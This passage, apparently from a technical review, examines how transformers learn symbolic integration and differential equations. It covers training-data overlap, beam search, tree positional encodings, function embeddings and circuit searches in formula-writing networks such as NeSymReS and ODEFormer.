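The forward-trained network provides further evidence. Its training set contained only functions that SymPy could integrate, yet it solved some that SymPy could not, including

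1 + 2cos(2x)/√(sin²(2x) + 1),

whose integral is x + sinh⁻¹(sin(2x)). This is again v′/√(v² + 1), now with v = sin(2x) and an added 1. Another example is (x tan(x) + log(x cos(x)) − 1)/log²(x cos(x)), which integrates to x/log(x cos(x)) and is an instance of the quotient rule in reverse. The network can't have copied these answers from its training data, since SymPy never supplied them. It may have combined forms that it had seen separately. Lample and Charton give examples but no count, however, and on backward problems as a whole this network did worse than SymPy.

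In *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) trained networks of Lample and Charton's type on a million examples from each generator, then tested them on problems dominated by one kind of function. The networks solved 86 to 92% of the mainly trigonometric integrals but only 55 to 80% of the mainly polynomial ones. Polynomials should be among the easiest problems for a network that has learned the rules in a calculus textbook, so this result fits recognition of familiar forms better than rule-following. But the networks may have learned the rules and got the numbers wrong, and Noorbakhsh and colleagues point to the numerical precision that high powers require.

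### Near-copies in the training data

A network could also do well by finding a similar problem in its training data and adjusting the answer. To see how often such a problem existed, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, replaced every digit in Lample and Charton's published data with the same placeholder and every minus sign with a plus. They then counted the test examples that had become identical to a training example. The highest share was 76% by the original counts, though Shafiq and colleagues cite it as 74%.

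The table lists these shares with the greedy accuracy of the network trained on each generator. The last column gives each network's accuracy on the non-matching problems in the worst case, where it solved every matching problem. The calculation assumes that the overlap was the same in the problems used to measure accuracy.

| Generator | Test examples with a match (%) | Greedy accuracy (%) | Lowest possible accuracy without a match (%) |
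|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 25 | 98.4 | 98 |
| Forward | 65 | 93.6 | 82 |
| By parts | 76 | 96.8 | 87 |

Near-copies that differ only in constants and signs can't explain most of the success. Accuracy was highest on the backward data, where such copies were rarest. Piotrowski and colleagues also trained two older, recurrent networks on the same data for an hour or two. The smaller one solved 18% of by-parts problems and the larger one 65%, although three-quarters of those problems had a match in the training data. Both did slightly better on backward problems.

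The shares are a rough measure. For example, 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) count as a match, although the first integrates to tan⁻¹(x) and the second to a logarithm, ½ log((x − 1)/(x + 1)). Two products that differ only in the order of their factors do not match, and neither do two formulas that differ by one function, although a network might also benefit from these similarities.

Barket and colleagues describe the overlap as possible data leakage, meaning that the training data reveals part of what the test is supposed to measure. The obvious check is to score test problems that match training examples separately from those that don't. Piotrowski and colleagues ran a similar check on a recurrent network that rewrote polynomials in a standard form. Between 5 and 15% of the test polynomials differed from a training example only in their variable names, and removing them lowered accuracy by just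 one or two points. No one appears to have published the same check for a network that integrates.

Even that check would not settle whether the network has learned the general form v′/√(v² + 1), with any function as v, or thousands of narrower templates that together cover most of what the generator produces. These two explanations differ only in degree, because a formula with its constants removed is itself a pattern. To distinguish them, a researcher could remove from the training data every problem in which this form occurs with, for example, a tangent inside v, and then test the network on those problems. None of the experiments so far has included this test.

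### Fifty attempts and an outside check

Increasing the number of candidates from one to 50 raises accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on integrals. On second-order differential equations it raises accuracy by 38 points, or two-thirds of the problems that greedy decoding got wrong. The check therefore contributes little to the results on integrals but a great deal to those on differential equations.

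The network must have narrowed the possibilities enormously, because fifty random formulas would have almost no chance of including a solution. But it often failed to rank a correct answer first. Part of the reason may be that a solution can be written in many forms, which split the probability between them. Suppose a network gives ten correct forms a probability of 9% each and one wrong formula 10%. It has put 90% of its probability on correct answers, but its most probable answer is wrong. A beam search that keeps ten or more candidates, with a program to test each one, solves this problem. When all 50 candidates fail, the cause may be the network's probabilities or the search.

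Lample and Charton's best example of equivalent answers is the equation

162x log(x) y′ + 2y³ log²(x) − 81y log(x) + 81y = 0.

All ten candidates in the beam were valid solutions. The first was 9√x √(1/log(x)) / √(c + 2x), and others included 9√x / √(c log(x) + 2x log(x)) and 9 / (√(c/x + 2) √log(x)). Some differ only in how they group the roots, while others also need a change of constant, such as 2c for c. The network's average probability per token was fairly high for all of them, at about 95% for the first candidate and 79% for the tenth.

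Lample and Charton call this ability "very intriguing" because they had not trained the network to find equivalent expressions. But the way they generated the data may account for it. The solution y = x log(c/x) leads to the equation xy′ − y + x = 0. If the program draws y = cx − x log(x) instead, it isolates c = y/x + log(x), differentiates to get 0 = y′/x − y/x² + 1/x, and multiplies by x², which yields the same equation. The generator can therefore pair one equation with several forms of its solution. A network that predicts the reference answers well has to spread its probability over those forms, whether or not it represents their equivalence. The ten solutions are therefore good evidence that the network isn't retrieving a single stored answer, but weaker evidence that it has learned any algebra connecting one form to another.

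### Starting from a translation network

Noorbakhsh and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn integration from less data if it had already learned something else. They took a large transformer that others had trained to translate English into Romanian and trained it further on a million mathematical examples per task. For comparison, they trained a network of the same size from random weights on the same examples. These are the percentages each solved with greedy decoding:

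| Starting point | Forward integrals | Backward integrals | By-parts integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 87.4 | 92.2 | 86.2 | 62.2 | 17.9 |
| Random weights | 79.4 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 71.8 | 39.9 |

Translation helped with two kinds of integral, made almost no difference to the third, and clearly hurt performance on differential equations. The choice of languages mattered little. In a second experiment with smaller networks and 100,000 examples per task, nine language pairs gave similar results, and no pair was best on every task.

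A translation network has learned no calculus, so whatever helped must be more general. Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggest that translation teaches a preference for the shortest output. Their figures don't fit this well, because the gain was nearly as large on forward integrals, whose solutions tend to be long, as on backward ones, whose solutions are short. Translation may also help by giving the network practice in matching distant symbols and copying them in a new order. The experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that any extensive earlier training gives better starting weights than random ones. Telling the two apart would require comparing the translation network with one pretrained on something other than language.

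Pretraining did little to help the networks solve problems from a different generator. After training on backward problems, the translation network solved 12.8% of forward problems, compared with 9.3% for the one that started from random weights. The experiment also provides another argument against near-copies as the explanation for the networks' success. A million backward examples must contain fewer near-copies of a given test problem than Lample and Charton's 40 million, yet even the network that started from random weights solved 83.4% of backward problems.

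The nine smaller networks also show how much an outside check can help. When an integral counted as solved if at least one of the nine got it right, accuracy was 12 to 21 points above that of the best single network. When at least five had to be right, accuracy ranged from 1 point below the best single network to 6 points above it. The additional correct answers usually came from only a minority of the networks.

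### When intermediate steps do not help

If a network followed the textbook method, giving it the result of an intermediate step should make its job easier. Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020) tested this in *Learning Advanced Mathematical Computations from Examples*, using transformers that predict properties of differential systems. These networks don't solve the equations, so the results may not carry over to networks that integrate.

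One task was to predict whether a system is stable at an equilibrium, a point where nothing changes. The system is stable there if it returns to that point after a small disturbance. Take

dx/dt = sin(y) − x,  dy/dt = x eʸ − 3y,

which has an equilibrium at x = y = 0. The standard method first differentiates each right-hand side with respect to each variable. The resulting table of derivatives is called the Jacobian, and at the equilibrium its rows are (−1, 1) and (1, −3). The next step is to find its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how fast disturbances grow or shrink. They satisfy λ² + 4λ + 2 = 0, so they are −2 + √2 and −2 − √2, or about −0.59 and −3.41. Both are negative, so the system is stable.

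A six-layer transformer correctly classified 96.4% of systems with two to five equations as stable or unstable. Half of the systems were stable. Charton and colleagues compared it with a text classifier that uses only the frequencies of tokens and short runs of tokens. The classifier scored 60.6%, so counting operators and variables is not enough to match the transformer. The transformer's accuracy stayed above 95% when the mix of operators differed from the training data, and was 78.7% on systems of six equations, which were larger than any it was trained on.

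Supplying the Jacobians during training did not improve accuracy. In another task, the network had to predict whether a partial differential equation has a solution and whether that solution dies away over time. Supplying the range of frequencies in the starting state, which the standard method needs, did not improve accuracy there either; it was 98.4% with or without this aid. The aid did make training more reliable, because networks trained without it often did no better than random guessing.

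Charton and colleagues conclude that their networks most probably use shortcuts. The experiment with Jacobians supports this only weakly, because the Jacobian would also fail to help a network that computed derivatives easily but made mistakes on the eigenvalues. Their results on controllability provide stronger evidence. A system is controllable if an outside input can steer it from any state near the equilibrium to any other. Testing this takes a long chain of steps, and the chain is longer still when the equations themselves change with time. Yet the networks did better on the time-dependent version, although with only two or three equations per system. Even a network with a single layer and vectors of 64 entries was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83% for answering "controllable" every time. So small a network seems unlikely to carry out the full calculation. A possible shortcut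 is to look at which variables appear in which equations, since this often determines whether a system is controllable, whatever the exact coefficients.

In a further task, the network had to predict the feedback matrix, a set of numbers that determines how to adjust the input so that a controllable system returns to equilibrium. Many matrices work, but the training data contained only the one given by a standard formula. The network came within 10% of every number in that matrix in 15.8% of cases, but its matrix stabilized the system in 66.5%. For systems of six equations, the figures were 0.4% and 41.5%. Each training problem had only one reference answer, so these alternatives can't reflect varied reference answers for the same problem, as the ten solutions in one beam could. Charton and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned a mathematical property of feedback matrices.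 But a matrix stabilizes the system as long as certain eigenvalues have negative real parts. This condition tolerates errors, so a poor approximation of the standard matrix may often meet it too.

Charton and colleagues also examined which tokens each of the networks' attention heads drew on, and found no interpretable pattern. From the first layer on, the heads spread their attention over far more tokens than is usual in networks trained on language. Probing the stability network for the entries of the Jacobian would test more directly whether it computes them.

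## How the network represents a mathematical expression

Before a network can apply any rule of calculus, it has to identify which tokens belong together. In prefix notation, an operator's second operand can be hard to locate because the whole first operand comes between them. In × + a b c, which stands for (a + b) × c, the second operand of × is c, four places after it.

In prefix notation, the start of an operator's second operand can be found by keeping a count, which starts at one just after the operator. The count goes up by one for each operator that takes two operands, goes down by one for each number or variable, and stays the same for functions of one argument, such as sin. When it reaches zero, the next token begins the second operand. For example, if the operator is followed by + a b c, the count goes to 2, 1 and 0 over the first three tokens, so c is the second operand. Attention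 can reach any position, but the right one depends on every token in between.

Operand order also complicates the representation, since + x 1 and + 1 x are different inputs to the network. If an expression contains ten operations, each a sum or product of two different operands, swapping operands alone can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences for the same expression.

Several groups have changed the input format to see what improves. A gain means that the added information was useful. An ordinary network may still work out this information itself, but more slowly or less reliably.

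### Eight networks on the same integrals

Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues thought that distant operands were holding transformers back. For *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* they trained eight networks, one for each combination of three choices:

- The network was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that reads tokens one after another and updates a memory as it goes.
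- The input and output were either single tokens or "subtrees", which present each node together with its children. As subtrees, × n x becomes (×, n, x), (n, –, –), (x, –, –), so every operator arrives with the top of both its operands.
- The integrand was written either in prefix notation or in postfix notation, where operators follow their operands. The answer was always in prefix notation.

The dataset pairs products of up to five simple functions, such as x, sin(x), log(x), √x and a constant n, with their derivatives. The test set contains 2,425 of the 12,122 pairs. The table gives the accuracies discussed in the paper and the number of wrong answers each implies.

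| Solver | Correct (%) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, tokens, prefix | 98.80 | 29 |
| LSTM, subtrees, prefix | 98.14 | 45 |
| LSTM, tokens, postfix integrand | 97.98 | 49 |
| Transformer, subtrees, prefix | 97.73 | 55 |
| Transformer, tokens, prefix | 97.48 | 61 |
| Mathematica | 98.30 | 41 |
| All eight networks together | 99.79 | 5 |

The evidence that distant operands cause the errors is weak. With subtrees, the transformer made six fewer errors, which could easily be chance, and the LSTM made sixteen more. The LSTM's lead over the transformer is larger, and Kubota and colleagues attribute it to the LSTM learning relative positions while the transformer learns absolute ones. But they tuned the LSTM's settings automatically and copied the transformer's from Lample and Charton, who trained on tens of millions of examples. The copied settings may have been a poor choice for fewer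 than 10,000 examples.

The wrong answers are more revealing. One integrand had the integral cot²(x) log²(x)/x. The LSTM that read single tokens in postfix notation answered

/ × × cos x pow cot x 2 log x x

which is wrong but well formed. The transformer that read prefix tokens wrote the same sequence with one × missing, which left the final x attached to nothing. Kubota and colleagues found that the token format tended to produce such extra or missing symbols when the formulas were long. The subtree format tended to produce short answers with one wrong node. The integral of 1/n⁴ with respect to x is x/n⁴, but three of the four subtree networks wrote x/n³ and the other wrote x/n². None of the four could integrate the constant n.

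To combine the networks, Kubota and colleagues differentiated all eight answers and kept one that matched the integrand. Only five problems were solved by none of the networks. Many failures therefore depended less on the integral's difficulty than on how a particular network read or wrote it. Kubota and colleagues also conclude that the networks integrate by different mechanisms. That doesn't follow from the accuracies, because networks of the same design also make different mistakes when they start from different weights. The nine networks that Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained differed only in the languages of their earlier training, and they too did much better when a problem counted as solved if any of the nine answers was correct. Eight networks with the same format but different starting weights would have been a useful control. The comparison with Mathematica is also uneven, because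 the networks had eight checked attempts at each problem and Mathematica had one.

Kubota and colleagues looked for the mechanisms in attention patterns. They gave an LSTM the derivatives of cos³(x)/x and cos⁴(x)/x, which are both instances of

−cosⁿ⁻¹(x) (cos(x) + nx sin(x)) / x².

The network's attention differed most between the two problems at the exponent of the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the network was applying the general formula, but almost any method could produce this pattern because the problems differ only in n. They also compared the 48 encoder heads of a transformer on a single integrand. The heads attended to different parts of the formula in the early layers and became more alike, and less focused, in the later ones. The researchers did not test whether any of these patterns affected the answer.

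### Giving each token its place in the tree

Fan, Prugel-Bennett and Middleton (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions*. They kept the size and layout of Lample and Charton's transformer and changed the positional information given to its encoder. Although the title refers to differential equations, the data are Lample and Charton's forward integration pairs, in which integrating f is written as the equation y′ = f(x).

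Each node gets an address. The root is 0, a left child adds a 0 to its parent's address, and a right child adds a 1. The expression 2x + 1, or + × 2 x 1, has these addresses:

| Token | + | × | 2 | x | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0 | 00 | 000 | 001 | 01 |

The final 1 would keep the address 01 no matter how long the first operand became, so the network no longer needs to count. It converts each address into a vector, combines that vector with the token's vector in a small recurrent network, and adds the result to the token's vector. The decoder still uses ordinary positions.

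Tree addresses raised accuracy by 1 percentage point with 500,000 training problems, 2.7 points with 1 million, 1.6 with 2 million and 2.4 with 5 million. Fan and colleagues put the random error on their 10,000 test problems at about half a point, so the gain at 500,000 would be weak evidence by itself, but four gains in a row are unlikely to be chance. Some of the improvement may come from the small recurrent network, which the ordinary transformer doesn't have. It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain with 20 million examples, the number on which Lample and Charton's forward-trained network solved 93.6% of its test problems.

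Other designs supply the same information differently. *SNIP++* (2026), a system that finds formulas to fit numerical data, keeps the ordinary positions and adds a vector that describes the path from each token towards the root. In *SymPlex* (2026), Park, Lu and colleagues built the tree into the attention itself. They label every pair of tokens as, for example, parent and child, siblings, or unrelated, and the network learns a vector r for each label. The attention score then becomes

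qₜ · (kₛ + r) / √d.

Their system found exact solutions to all seven partial differential equations they tried. But it also differs from an ordinary solver in its training method and in a rule that blocks invalid formulas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the attention. Such designs are still unusual. Barket and colleagues, who used tree-based networks to choose integration methods, knew of only one earlier case in mathematics.

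Park and colleagues argue that standard attention cannot capture the structure of a formula effectively. By contrast, He, Sedoc and Rodu (2021) proved in *Trees in Transformers* that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can recover the shape of any tree up to a fixed length. The proof has little practical relevance because the network it constructs is in effect an enormous lookup table. For sequences of nine tokens drawn from eight symbols, it needs vectors of almost 35,000 entries, compared with 512 in Lample and Charton's network.

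In more relevant experiments, they trained ordinary transformers and transformers with tree positions to modify trees of numbers, for example by adding the parent's value to each node.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, tree positions (%) | Training steps, ordinary | Training steps, tree positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the tree | 100 | 100 | 7,440 | 8,280 |
| Add the parent | 99.97 | 100 | 62,400 | 50,180 |
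| Add the sibling's left child | 99.6 | 99.1 | 37,100 | 17,920 |
| Add the parent and grandparent | 13.2 | 14.4 | 27,900 | 55,367 |

The ordinary transformers learned the structure, usually more slowly than those with tree positions, except where tree positions did not help either. Unlike an integrator's input, theirs contained brackets, which mark where each group of nodes begins and ends. Fan and colleagues' ordinary network had no brackets in its input. It was behind the network with tree positions after the first of 60 passes through the data, and the gap grew over the rest. An ordinary integrator therefore probably recovers most of the tree but makes mistakes that explicit tree positions would prevent.

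### When x + 1 becomes 1 + x

Even with tree addresses, the network receives different inputs for x + 1 and 1 + x, because swapping the operands also swaps their addresses.

Fan and colleagues tried two remedies. Both start by exchanging the operands of a sum or product in the problem, which leaves the solution unchanged. The simpler remedy adds the altered problems to the training data with their original answers. The other is contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give equivalent problems similar vectors. If zᵢ is the vector for a problem, scaled to length 1, and zᵢ⁺ is the vector for its altered version, training also minimises

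−log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ⁺ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ],

where the sum runs over the other vectors in the batch and the temperature τ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. The loss falls as zᵢ moves towards zᵢ⁺ and away from the rest. For the vector of a whole problem, Fan and colleagues took the encoder's output at the first token. These are the accuracies of networks trained on 500,000 original problems:

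| Training | Sequence positions (%) | Tree addresses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| With the contrastive objective | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| With altered problems added | 60.3 | 62.4 |

Adding the altered problems worked better with both kinds of position. The contrastive objective made the network with sequence positions slightly worse. On Lample and Charton's own forward and by-parts test sets, the network with tree addresses and altered problems again did best, with 67.0% and 64.6%, but these scores were only 0.4 and 0.3 points higher than the contrastive version's.

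One possible reason is that an altered problem trains the whole network to give the right answer, while the contrastive objective acts on a single vector that the decoder may not rely on much. The objective was also weak because Fan and colleagues set τ to 1, without trying other values. At that setting, a perfect match counts only e² (about 7.4) times as much as the worst possible mismatch. The altered problems also had the advantage of doubling the data, and therefore the number of training steps. The same table does not include a network trained on a million original problems, which would show how much of the gain came from the swaps.

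They also did not measure how often a network gives equivalent answers to both versions of a problem. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in much smaller networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*. One of their tasks was addition modulo 100, where only the remainder after division by 100 counts. A network that gets every sum right gives a + b and b + a the same answer, even if it has memorized them separately. So the researchers removed every sum containing a chosen number from the training data and tested the network on those sums, checking only whether its answers to a + b and b + a agreed.

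On unfamiliar numbers, the network's answers to a + b and b + a agreed more often than the 1 time in 100 expected from independent guesses, but much less often than on familiar numbers. Its activations for a + b and b + a were also more alike than those for other pairs with the same sum. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity but that it is "not robust". They found no sign that the networks treat zero as special, since none could reliably add zero to a number missing from its training data.

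A designer can also make the order of terms irrelevant from the start. *Learning to Unscramble* (2026) describes a network that simplifies sums. The network represents each term as one vector and uses no positions, so reordering the terms cannot change its decision. A general solver can't discard positions in this way, because it would then represent x/2 and 2/x identically.

### Functions as vectors

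*Func-JEPA* describes an encoder trained on what functions do instead of how they look on the page. It reads a formula in prefix notation and returns a vector of 256 numbers. The aim is for the geometry of these vectors to match that of the functions on the interval from −π to π, as defined by the inner product

⟨f, g⟩ = (1/2π) ∫ (f g + ¼ f′g′) dx.

A program calculates the length of f's vector, √⟨f, f⟩, from the values of f and its derivative, so the network has to learn only the direction. The vectors for sin(x) and cos(x) should be at right angles because the functions' inner product is zero, and the vector for 2sin(x) should point the same way as the vector for sin(x) but be twice as long. The formulas x + 1 and 1 + x describe the same function, so they should have the same vector. In tests on functions outside the training data, the vectors for two ways of writing the same function were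 on average about 7% as far apart as the vectors for two random functions.

Differentiation and integration then become operations on vectors. Smaller networks take the vector of f and predict the vector of f′ or of an antiderivative. A prediction counts as correct if the closest vector in a list of candidates belongs to the right function. The derivative network was correct 82.0% of the time with 3,956 candidates, and the integration network was correct 67.0% of the time with 11,196. The correct antiderivative was among the five closest candidates 91.9% of the time.

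Choosing an answer from a list is easier than writing one. The integration network's prediction typically missed its target by 18% of the target's length, which is more than the typical distance to the nearest different function, 13%. When a decoder turned predicted derivatives back into formulas, 74.8% of the formulas had the right shape, but only 6.8% had exactly the right constants.

The full solver therefore uses the vectors only to suggest answers. It decodes several candidates, adjusts their constants, combines them, and accepts an answer only if SymPy confirms that its derivative is the integrand. It solved 91.7% of 300 test integrands and 66.7% of 30 harder ones, while SymPy's own integrator solved 99.3% and 100%. Decoding and adjusting constants solved only 5 of the 30 harder problems. Most of the other 15 were solved after the author added procedures for integration by parts and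 substitution, which break a problem into pieces for the networks to integrate.

The method also depends heavily on the functions it was trained on. It solved 19.5 to 25% of the problems sampled from Lample and Charton's three integration test sets, while their network solved 97.5 to 99.5%. Vectors on which calculus approximately works are evidently possible, but Lample and Charton's network was not trained to form them and still does far better on its own problems.

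### What an ordinary integrator's activations contain

An ordinary solver might still form something similar by itself. *Func-JEPA* includes one of the few direct examinations of Lample and Charton's trained integrator. The paper averages the encoder's final vectors over all the tokens of an integrand to get one vector per function, then compares these vectors for 4,000 functions.

The angles between the integrator's vectors had almost no relation to how similar the functions' values were. The correlation was 0.012, compared with 0.946 for the new encoder. On average, fewer than one of the ten functions closest to a given one by the integrator's vectors was among the ten that were actually closest.

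Probes still recovered a great deal of information from the integrator's vectors. One probe learned to predict the vector of f′ from the vector of f, and the right derivative was among its five closest candidates 97.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the new encoder, which had been trained on derivatives. Other probes predicted a function's average value and how much it oscillates, with errors of 0.21 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. Both errors were lower than on the new encoder, although the integrator was trained only on formulas, not on numerical values of functions.

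The integrator's vectors have to preserve the formula in some detail, or the decoder could not write the integral. A probe trained on 20,000 examples may be doing part of the mathematics itself from that information, so its results do not show that the integrator calculates derivatives or averages. Integration also doesn't obviously require the derivative of the integrand, so a probe for parts of the antiderivative would be closer to the task.

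The rules of arithmetic determine which parts of an expression a network should combine first. In (4 + 3) × 2, it should combine 4 with 3 before bringing in the 2. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on school mathematics learned something of this structure from their training data and used it to build the meaning of a whole expression from its parts. For a network that integrates functions, the corresponding parts would be subexpressions such as the v in v′/√(v² + 1).

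Activation patching could test whether an integrator uses them. Researchers would run the network on two integrands of this form with different functions as v, then copy the activations at the tokens of v under the root from the first run into the second. If the network represents v as a unit and computes its answer from those activations, the second output should change to sinh⁻¹ of the first function. If it gets v from the numerator, as a solver that integrates v′ term by term would, the output should stay the same.

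## Circuits inside networks that write formulas

No one appears to have published a circuit for a network that integrates. Kubota and colleagues compared attention patterns but did not intervene on them, and *Func-JEPA* probed only averaged encoder vectors. *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines* (2024) reports attribution scores for input tokens, but the networks it studies do not write integrals.

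The most closely related circuits come from symbolic regression, in which a network reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits it. For example, given the points (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 10), it should write x² + 1. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) searched such a network for the components that lead it to write particular operators.

### A network that reads data points

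They chose NeSymReS, which Biggio and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has a lot in common with Lample and Charton's integrator. Its 100 million training formulas come from the same kind of generator, and its decoder writes prefix notation one token at a time. Its encoder also has six layers, eight heads in each attention block and vectors of 512 entries.

The encoder takes a set of data points, which has no order, so it doesn't encode positions. Each layer has two attention blocks. In the first, 50 learned vectors attend to the data points, and in the second, the data points attend to those 50 vectors. This takes less computation than having every point attend to every other. The decoder writes a placeholder for each constant, and a separate optimisation program finds its value afterwards.

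NeSymReS is much less accurate on its task than the integrators are on theirs. With a beam width of 32, it recovered 61.3% of 10,000 formulas without constants. Logarithms were especially hard for it. They occurred 56 times in the formulas it recovered and 1,676 times in a group of formulas about half as large that it could not recreate at all.

### Searching for a circuit

Suppose the data come from x₁ + sin(x₂), which is + x₁ sin x₂ in prefix notation. Once the decoder has written + x₁, the next token should be sin. The tokens written so far don't indicate a sine, so the information has to come from the encoder. Van Breda and Acar looked for the parts of the encoder that supply it and left the decoder intact.

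The encoder has 12 attention blocks and an output block, each with eight heads and an MLP, which makes 117 components. These have 2¹¹⁷, or about 10³⁵, possible subsets, far too many to test. The search program, PATCHES, therefore works by simulated evolution. It represents a candidate circuit as 117 numbers between 0 and 1 and leaves out every component whose number is above 0.5. In each of 250 generations it draws 40 candidates, scores them, and shifts the distribution it draws from towards the best ones. The score, which it tries to make as small as possible, is

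F(C) = |C| + 100 Σᵢ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)),

where |C| is the number of components in the circuit, Sᵢ is a measure of performance and Tᵢ is the minimum required. Falling one percentage point short of a minimum costs as much as keeping one more component.

To neutralise a component, the researchers replaced its output. Mean patching uses the component's average output over 1,000 training formulas. Resample patching uses its average output over altered versions of the same formula, with other operators in place of sin. A variant of resample patching uses only the closest substitute, such as cos.

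A circuit had to meet three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** With everything outside the circuit neutralised, performance stays within 10 percentage points of the full network's.
- **Completeness.** With the circuit neutralised and everything else intact, performance falls to 25% or less.
- **Minimality.** Neutralising any one component of the circuit as well takes performance at least 10 points below the full network's.

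Van Breda and Acar measured performance by accuracy and by logit. Accuracy was how often the right operator was the decoder's first choice, or among its first two or three. The logit was the score the decoder gave that operator before converting scores to probabilities. For each operator, they used 100 formulas in the search and another 400 to test the result. All of these formulas contained the operator, and the network could recover every formula. They excluded cosines from the sine formulas so that the two could not be confused.

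### The circuit for sine

With mean patching and accuracy as the measure, the search for sine produced a circuit of 57 components, just under half of the encoder. These are its results on the test formulas:

| Components left intact | sin ranked first (%) | sin in top two (%) | sin in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 73 | 83 | 100 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 57 in the circuit | 70 | 79 | 100 |
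| The other 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 57-component circuit for sine does almost as well as the whole encoder, and the rest of the encoder can't produce a sine without it. This is good causal evidence about where the information travels, but it doesn't show what the components compute. The experiments did not test whether any of them detects that the data rise and fall regularly. Van Breda and Acar found that the circuits for sin, cos and tan were no more like each other than like the circuits for addition or powers, although one would expect all three to share a periodicity detector if the network had one. The only component that all the circuits shared was the MLP in the output block. The others were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

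Changing the search method also produced different circuits. Searching with logits instead of accuracy gave a sine circuit of 52 components, which ranked sin first in 79% of cases, more often than the full network did. Resample patching gave circuits of 62 and 63 components, and replacing sin only with cos gave one of 69.

None of the three criteria tests whether a circuit writes sin only when it should. All 500 formulas contain a sine, and the researchers measured performance only at the point where sin was the right answer. A circuit that pushed the decoder towards sin regardless of the data could pass. A useful control would be to run the sine circuit on data from formulas without a sine and count how often sin ranked first.

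### Twenty-eight circuits, thirteen of them correct

The researchers found 28 circuits for eight operators, each with 47 to 91 components (40 to 78% of the encoder). They think the circuits are this large because the network has a vocabulary of about 20 tokens, which forces it to spread information about each token widely. Thirteen circuits met all three criteria.

Of the 12 circuits found with mean patching, 11 were correct, compared with 2 of the 16 found with either form of resample patching. Resample patching often failed to remove the behaviour. Even when it was applied to the whole encoder, addition was among the decoder's top three predictions 99% of the time. Addition and multiplication are so common in the training formulas that the decoder predicts them when it has no information from the encoder. No circuit in the encoder could therefore be complete for addition.

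The results for logarithms show how much a circuit can depend on the measure used to find it. The full network ranked log first only 31% of the time. The circuit found using accuracy did so 66% of the time, and the one found using logits never did. The logit circuit still counts as correct because its average logit was close enough to the full network's. The accuracy circuit counts as correct because it did better than the full network, although the formal definition of faithfulness limits differences in both directions.

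Van Breda and Acar regard such improvements as evidence that the circuits are specialised. For each operator, they took 100 formulas where the full network's top three choices did not include the right token. The circuits alone had it in their top three in up to 23.2% of these cases. Van Breda and Acar suggest that the rest of the encoder was interfering. A circuit biased towards its own operator would produce the same improvement, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

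The search also extended beyond single operators to monomials and sums of monomials. A monomial is a constant times powers of variables, like the formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g). The search found a correct circuit of 69 components for monomials, and two of its heads could be exchanged for others without harm. The circuit for sums of monomials narrowly failed because its first-choice accuracy was 11 points below the full network's, exceeding the limit of 10.

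### Would a probe have found the same components?

Van Breda and Acar used circuits that had passed causal tests to check whether methods needing less computation identified the same components. For each circuit, they picked ten components inside it and ten outside, and trained probes on each to predict whether the formula contained the operator. Half of the examples contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

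For the sine circuit described above, the probes were 94% accurate on components inside it and 93% on components outside. The 60 components outside cannot make the network write a sine, but they still contain nearly all the information needed to detect one. The figures were 98% and 97% for cosine, and 96% and 88% for logarithms, which had the largest gap. Only two of the 28 comparisons, both for logarithms, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

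*Func-JEPA*'s probes of Lample and Charton's integrator are highly accurate, but given this result, we can infer little from that accuracy about which parts of the integrator matter, or whether it uses the derivative of the integrand at all.

Ranking components one at a time did no better. The researchers neutralised each component separately, measured the change in the logit for sin, and restored components to a fully neutralised encoder, starting with the most important. Restoring the first 50 made no difference, and the encoder needed nearly all its components to meet the threshold. Components evidently work in combinations that a one-by-one ranking misses, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a behaviour that needs two components together.

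A more common search method goes through the layers in order and drops each component that seems unnecessary. It usually found larger circuits than PATCHES, such as 87 components instead of 50 for logarithms. For sine, with mean patching and accuracy, the two circuits were almost the same size, at 56 and 57 components. Dropping components in a fixed order can go wrong because an early choice may make a later component necessary.

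### Inferring a differential equation

Symbolic regression comes closer to calculus when the data describe a changing system. *ODEFormer* (2023) introduces a transformer that reads noisy measurements of a system over time and writes the differential equations that govern it. The model handles only first-order equations and needs measurements of every variable.

A natural method for ODEFormer would be to estimate how fast each quantity is changing and then find a formula for that rate. In a three-month exploratory project, researchers looked for signs of this method in the model's activations. They gave it S-shaped curves, which are steep in the middle and flat at both ends. One attention head in the encoder attended mostly to the steep part. A linear probe could predict when the curve was steepest, but not how steep it was there. Estimating derivatives would require the steepness, whereas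 the timing is available to any network that can locate the middle of the curve.

Probes found little sign that any layer records how well the current candidate formula fits the data, as one might if the network compared candidates with the data. For systems of two linear equations, probes recovered the eigenvalues, which determine whether the system grows, decays or oscillates, less accurately than the coefficients that the network has to write. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the network works out the eigenvalues first. The researchers also found that the decoder settles the sign of a term late. On an exponentially decreasing curve, its sixth layer favoured a plus sign, and its eighth changed this to a minus.

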